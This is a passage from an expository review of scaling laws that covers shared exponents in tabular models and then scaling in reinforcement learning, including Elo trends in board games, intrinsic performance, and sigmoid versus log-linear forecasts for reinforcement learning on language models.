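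| Random forest | 0.29 | 11 times |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.56 | 3.5 times |
| Linear models | 0.70 | 2.7 times |
| Support vector machines | 0.71 | 2.7 times |

The shared exponents fit the curves almost as well as separate ones, losing at most about 1 percent of the explained variation. They also transferred reasonably well. Ding left out one table, took the exponent from the others, and fitted only the coefficient and floor to the missing table. The typical loss was again about 1 percent for random forests, boosted trees and linear models, and 3.5 percent for support vector machines. Ridge and lasso regression, two other linear methods, gave unstable or meaningless exponents.

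But the good fits don't show that the tables have the same exponent. A standard statistical comparison favored separate exponents for every method. Ding also generated artificial curves whose exponents differed from table to table, and a shared exponent fitted those just as well. As in the comparison of translation networks, the other fitted constants can compensate for a wrong exponent within the measured range. The test didn't include forecasts for larger datasets.

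The same flexibility may explain an apparent conflict with *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, which found that different methods could share an exponent on the same dataset. Ding found that the same method could have the same exponent on different datasets, while exponents differed more than twofold between methods. If both patterns held exactly, every method would have the same exponent on every dataset. The students also used the same settings at every dataset size. Better tuning might have changed the exponents, so the differences between methods may partly reflect how well those settings suited each method.

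## 2021 to 2026: carrying the method to reinforcement learning

The models discussed so far learned from examples collected beforehand. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a reward that depends on the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. Developers train game-playing programs this way, and they also improve the reasoning of language models by rewarding correct answers to math and programming problems.

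### What changes when rewards replace examples

A model that learns from rewards generates its own data, and the data changes as the model improves. Researchers therefore can't use Baidu's method of preparing training sets of different sizes and comparing the results. Most plot the score against compute instead, often at successive points in a single run, so their graphs are training curves rather than learning curves in the sense of the earlier studies.

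The score is also less regular than a loss. The share of problems solved can't exceed 100 percent, and a game's points depend on what its designer chose to reward. In the video game StarPilot, an agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) points out that averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but averaging 15 or 20 takes little more skill. The score can therefore rise sharply while the agent is learning at a steady pace.

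Reinforcement learning often has no fixed test distribution either. An image classifier is tested on the same photos however good it is, but an agent's actions determine which situations it encounters, and in a two-player game the result also depends on the opponent. This matters less for language models because developers can test them on a fixed set of problems.

### Board games: a straight line in Elo

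Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which are defined by the results of games between players. A player rated d points above an opponent should score

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 91 percent.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, applied these ratings to Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, an algorithm that has a network learn by playing against itself with the help of a tree search. The training took only about 500 GPU-hours. Jones credits Hestness and colleagues with bringing scaling laws to the attention of present-day researchers.

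In each run, the rating followed a rough S-shape, from random play up to a plateau. The best rating at each level of compute stayed flat at first, then rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, then went flat again at perfect play. On every board, the straight section rose about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

Doubling the compute therefore adds about 150 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 70 percent. Jones rounds this to two thirds and compares it to a much simpler game, in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute wins that game exactly two thirds of the time. Jones suggests that a Hex network might similarly have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, but says the match may be a coincidence.

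Results on small boards also predicted results on larger ones, and the predictions became more accurate as Jones added more small boards to the fit. The compute needed for perfect play grew sevenfold with each step in board size. Unlike Baidu, which had extrapolated to more data for the same task, Jones extrapolated to a harder task.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) showed that if a player's Elo rating rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, its playing strength rises as a power of compute. A rating of r corresponds to a strength of 10^(r/400), and a player's expected score is its share of the two players' combined strength. Logarithms and power laws had been competing descriptions of the same scores in image recognition, but here they describe the same result, with the logarithm applying to rating and the power law to strength.

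Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero networks on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game of five in a row on a board whose quarters rotate. In both games, playing strength grew as compute to the power 0.55. With ample compute, it grew as model size to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. The best model size should therefore grow as compute to the power of about 0.63, which is the first exponent divided by the second. The sizes of the best networks in the experiment followed this rule.

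Jones's results for Hex correspond to a compute exponent of about 1.3, which suggests that the similar exponents for the other two games don't reflect a universal value. Neumann and Gros could not explain the gap. The games differ, and so do the networks, since Jones made them deeper as well as wider. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that the slope in Hex stayed constant across board sizes, so board size doesn't seem to be the cause.

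In Connect Four and Pentago, the networks' loss on positions labeled by a perfect solver poorly predicted how well they played, so researchers who had plotted the loss, as is done for language models, could have missed the scaling trend in playing strength. That trend held until play was nearly perfect, then stopped. Researchers can use a solver to find that limit in Connect Four, but forecasters have no solver for most tasks.

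### Intrinsic performance

Many tasks have no opponents, so agents can't be given Elo ratings on them. Hilton and colleagues replaced the average score with what they call intrinsic performance. They start with a family of models of different sizes, all trained the same way. An agent's intrinsic performance is the smallest amount of compute with which any model in that family reaches the agent's average score.

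If training an agent to average 15 points in StarPilot takes at least 10^15 operations, then every agent with that average has an intrinsic performance of 10^15, even if its own training took four times as many. It no longer matters that the points are uneven, because the measure depends on them only to identify which agents are equally good.

For the most efficient models, intrinsic performance equals compute by definition, so that relationship can't count as a discovery. What the researchers could test was how intrinsic performance, I, depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of interactions with the game, E. They found that

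I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E)

fitted well after an early period of training. N_c and E_c are fitted constants, and the other two exponents determine β. This is essentially the joint formula that Kaplan and colleagues had used for language models, with interactions in place of tokens and I^(−β) in place of the loss.

The formula also gives the best model size, which grows as compute to the power 1/(1 + α_N/α_E).

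| Task | Exponent for the best model size | Parameters for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Three video games, including StarPilot | 0.40 to 0.65 | 2.5 to 4.5 times |
| Labeling handwritten digits for rewards | 0.66 to 0.80 | 4.6 to 6.3 times |
| Dota 2, one player against one | 0.76 | 5.8 times |

The range includes both Chinchilla's 0.50 and Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73. Hilton and colleagues suggest that careful measurement might give about 0.5 everywhere, but consider their own results inconclusive. They measured at different points in the same runs, a practice Hoffmann and colleagues had criticized in OpenAI's language work, instead of planning a separate run for each budget.

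The coefficients differed far more than the exponents. A model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits to be compute-efficient. One likely reason is that rewards in Dota 2 arrive long after the actions that earned them. To test this, the researchers made the digit task harder by having the algorithm credit each reward to many earlier answers as well as the latest one. The number of interactions needed for 99 percent accuracy grew roughly linearly with how far back the credit extended. Delay therefore mostly changed the coefficient and had little effect on the exponent, although undertrained models made the result less clear.

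Intrinsic performance can't forecast the score of a larger run, because nobody knows how much compute an average score takes until a model in the family has reached it. The researchers could avoid this limitation in two games, where another measure of skill improves smoothly. In Dota 2 it was TrueSkill, a rating similar to Elo, although the fit was worse at high ratings, possibly because the models were nearing the best they could do. In CoinRun, where an agent either reaches the coin or fails, it was the ratio of failures to successes. This ratio fell as a power of intrinsic performance, with an exponent of 0.40 on the easy setting and 0.48 on the hard one, so ten times the compute would cut it to about 40 percent of its previous value on the easy setting and 33 percent on the hard one.

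### Elo without an opponent

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a way to forecast performance in single-player games. They used StarPilot and Craftax, a game in which an agent explores, fights and descends through a dungeon. They had every pair of agents play the same 1,024 levels and counted the agent with more points on each level as the winner. They then used these artificial matches to give each agent an Elo rating.

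| Game | Elo points per tenfold compute | Exponent for strength | Expected score with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 1.3 | 70% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 59% |
| StarPilot | 241 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Craftax | 224 | 0.56 | 60% |

The last three rows look alike, but a win means something different when two agents never meet, so the resemblance may be an accident.

The team fitted the line to budgets of 10^15 to 10^17 operations and tested it at 10^18 and 10^19. At 10^18 it was off by about 40 points in each game. At 10^19 it was about 80 points too high in both, an error of 11 percentage points in the expected score. A line fitted to the average number of points extrapolated much worse, especially in Craftax.

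The Elo line also seems to bend. In runs that used the predicted model size at both budgets, the last tenfold increase in compute added about 210 points in StarPilot, where the line predicted 241, and about 123 in Craftax, where it predicted 224.

The exponents for the best model size were 0.44 and 0.43, with size measured as operations per frame. They came from separate runs for each budget, with settings tuned to match, and are closer to 0.5 than most earlier measurements in games.

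Craftax also produced a reversal. The larger of two models did better at 10^14 operations, the smaller at 3 × 10^14, and the larger again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think this happens because agents first learn to fight enemies, then discover that entering the dungeon yields more reward and stop fighting. Replacing one skill with another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller model benefits from having played more. Nothing comparable would cause a classifier trained on a fixed dataset to lose a skill. The researchers conclude that a single scaling law may not cover every reinforcement learning task.

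### Language models: an S-shaped curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, carried out the largest of these studies, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 math problems. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer, and a program checked the answer. The team held back 1,000 of the problems and measured the share of correct answers on them as training went on. It summarized each run with a sigmoid curve:

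score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the score approaches as compute grows. C is the compute used so far. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point.

In the longest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then trained to 100,000. The score closely followed the forecast and levelled off near 0.65, compared with a predicted ceiling of 0.645. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 45,000.

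The first test was easier than it sounds, because the model had little left to gain. The published constants put the 8-billion-parameter model at 93 percent of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98 percent by 100,000. A prediction of no improvement after 50,000 GPU-hours would have been wrong by at most 0.03.

The choice of formula still affected the predicted ceiling. A power law with an upper limit, fitted to the same first 50,000 hours, put the ceiling at 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered this to 0.74, while the sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. The power law gave the right ceiling only when the team fitted it to late training alone, after most of the improvement had happened. Three runs of the same recipe suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling.

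### What moved the ceiling, and what only the speed

In early tests at 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours or somewhat more, a few choices raised the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it the most, from 0.52 to 0.61. Separate programs generate the model's answers and calculate its updates, and small rounding differences between them can distort training. Replacing a popular training objective called DAPO with a newer one, CISPO, also raised the ceiling substantially. Other choices, such as how to rescale the rewards, mostly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

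The team combined the best choices into a recipe it calls ScaleRL, then varied the size of the run in several ways.

| Run | C_mid, in GPU-hours | B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Room for longer reasoning | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

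Larger batches and longer reasoning slowed the model's improvement at first but raised the score it could eventually reach. Suppose a small-batch run and a large-batch run both start from a score of 0.30. At 16,000 GPU-hours, the formula gives 0.60 for the small batch and 0.53 for the large one. The curves cross at about 38,000 hours, and by 100,000 the large batch leads by 0.64 to 0.61. A team that compared only the scores at 16,000 hours would have chosen the wrong batch size for a 100,000-hour run.

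Whether a choice affects the ceiling also depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time in the finished recipe, the ceilings stayed within about 0.02 of each other. Even the lower-precision arithmetic, which had lowered the ceiling by 0.09 in the early tests, made little difference to the smaller model. The paper is inconsistent about one choice, the method for generating answers while training continues. According to the abstract, it mainly affects efficiency, but an appendix lists it among the few choices that shift the ceiling.

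This division resembles Baidu's claim in 2017 that better designs change the coefficient and not the exponent, but it separates different things. C_mid corresponds to the coefficient, because changing it slides the curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape. B corresponds to the exponent. Far beyond the midpoint, the sigmoid becomes

score ≈ A − (A − R₀) × (C_mid / C)^B

which is a power law with exponent B approaching a ceiling. That ceiling corresponds to a loss floor, which Baidu left out of its best-fit curves.

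Khatri and colleagues count both C_mid and the exponent B as efficiency, so a choice that affects only efficiency can still change the exponent. For example, switching the finished recipe back to the DAPO objective lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. The team found it difficult to estimate a margin of error for B, so this is weak evidence against Baidu's claim. The ceiling is a bigger departure from that claim, since two methods with different ceilings will end up with different performance however much compute the developer adds.

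### Two curves through the same points

Other researchers describe similar runs without any ceiling. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on math problems. They found that the share of wrong answers falls as a power law of compute, with an exponent that grows with model size but levels off:

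exponent = K / (1 + N₀ / N)

where N is the number of parameters, K is the largest exponent possible and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half of it. Fits to models of up to 32 billion parameters closely predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn, and the same formula fitted Llama 3 models.

A power law in the error rate with no floor implies that every model would eventually solve every problem. Khatri and colleagues got the same forecast from their power law and rejected it. The best model in the Qwen study solved about 59 percent of the test problems, so the results could not show whether accuracy had a ceiling below 100 percent.

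A still simpler description is a straight line in the logarithm of compute, so that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. This can be hard to distinguish from a sigmoid. Suppose a model scores 0.433, 0.500 and 0.567 at 8, 16 and 32 units of compute. The straight line passes through all three points, but so does a sigmoid that rises from 0.30 to 0.70 with a midpoint of 16 units and a steepness of 1.

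| Compute | Straight line | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| 16 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 32 | 0.567 | 0.567 |
| 64 | 0.633 | 0.620 |
| 128 | 0.700 | 0.656 |
| 1,024 | 0.900 | 0.694 |

At 1,024 units, the line predicts that the model will fail on 10 percent of the problems, and the sigmoid predicts about 31 percent. The line can't hold indefinitely, because it passes a success rate of 1.0 at about 2,900 units. But at 64 units, twice the compute of the last measurement, the two predictions differ by 0.013. That is less than the margin of error in the ceilings of the ScaleRL runs, so doubling the compute would barely test which curve is right.

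Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran this comparison on real models. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model once on math alone and once on math with some programming problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Over the fitted steps, both curves matched the data almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99, and were often nearly indistinguishable.

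Neither curve was consistently better at forecasting the rest. The math-only run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run began to level off, and the sigmoid better predicted its average score and results on several tests. Both curves were less reliable for programming and planning tests than for math. The ScaleRL and Qwen2.5 teams had checked their forecasts on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, which is an easier test of a forecast.

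Cheng and colleagues also offer a theory of why both formulas fit. In their simplified model, a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and training mainly makes it pick working strategies more often. Over a limited stretch of training, both formulas approximate the resulting scores, with an error that grows as the square of the stretch's length. The calculated error stays below 1 percent as long as the probability of picking a working strategy rises by no more than 30 percentage points. The theory explains the good fits, but it does not support either formula far outside the measured range.

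### Forecasting from the loss before reinforcement learning

A language model first learns to predict text, which is called pretraining, and reinforcement learning then trains it further. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the loss at the end of pretraining predicts the score after reinforcement learning. The experiments used chess because it takes little enough compute to repeat both stages many times. Models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters learned to predict moves in human games. After brief training on worked examples, reinforcement learning rewarded them for solving chess puzzles.

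Most of the runs were too short to show a ceiling, so the team used a straight line:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

The first term is the score at a reference amount of reinforcement learning compute, C_ref, and g is the gain from each further tenfold increase. Models with a lower pretraining loss almost always had a higher score. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.93 at the smallest reference compute and 0.99 at the largest, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by lowest loss and by highest score gives the same order. The gain g was larger for models pretrained on more moves, and slightly larger for bigger models.

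Combined with a Chinchilla-style formula for the pretraining loss, this lets a developer estimate a model's final score before training it. The formula predicts the loss from model size and data, f converts that loss into a score, and g adds the effect of more reinforcement learning. The team used this method to split a total compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from about 20 percent where a 50-million-parameter model was best to 28 percent where a 680-million-parameter model was best.

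This makes the older scaling laws useful in reinforcement learning, even though the score follows a different curve. But the chess models all learned from the same kind of games, so their losses differed mainly because of model size and the amount of data. A developer who changes the kind of data may find that the same loss leads to a different score. The estimate of g also failed on easy puzzles, where strong models were close to solving everything.

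The forecast also applies only to a model's success with one attempt per puzzle. When the larger models had 16 attempts, reinforcement learning barely improved the share of puzzles they solved at least once, and sometimes lowered it slightly, while more pretraining often helped. Cheng and colleagues found something similar with up to 1,024 attempts, especially in math. But on one planning task where the original model rarely succeeded, reinforcement learning raised the share solved from 34 to 51 percent.

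Shen and colleagues repeated the main test on text with a single model of 1 billion parameters, saved at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical pretraining. The versions with a lower pretraining loss again scored higher after reinforcement learning on math problems, and those trained on more text improved faster.
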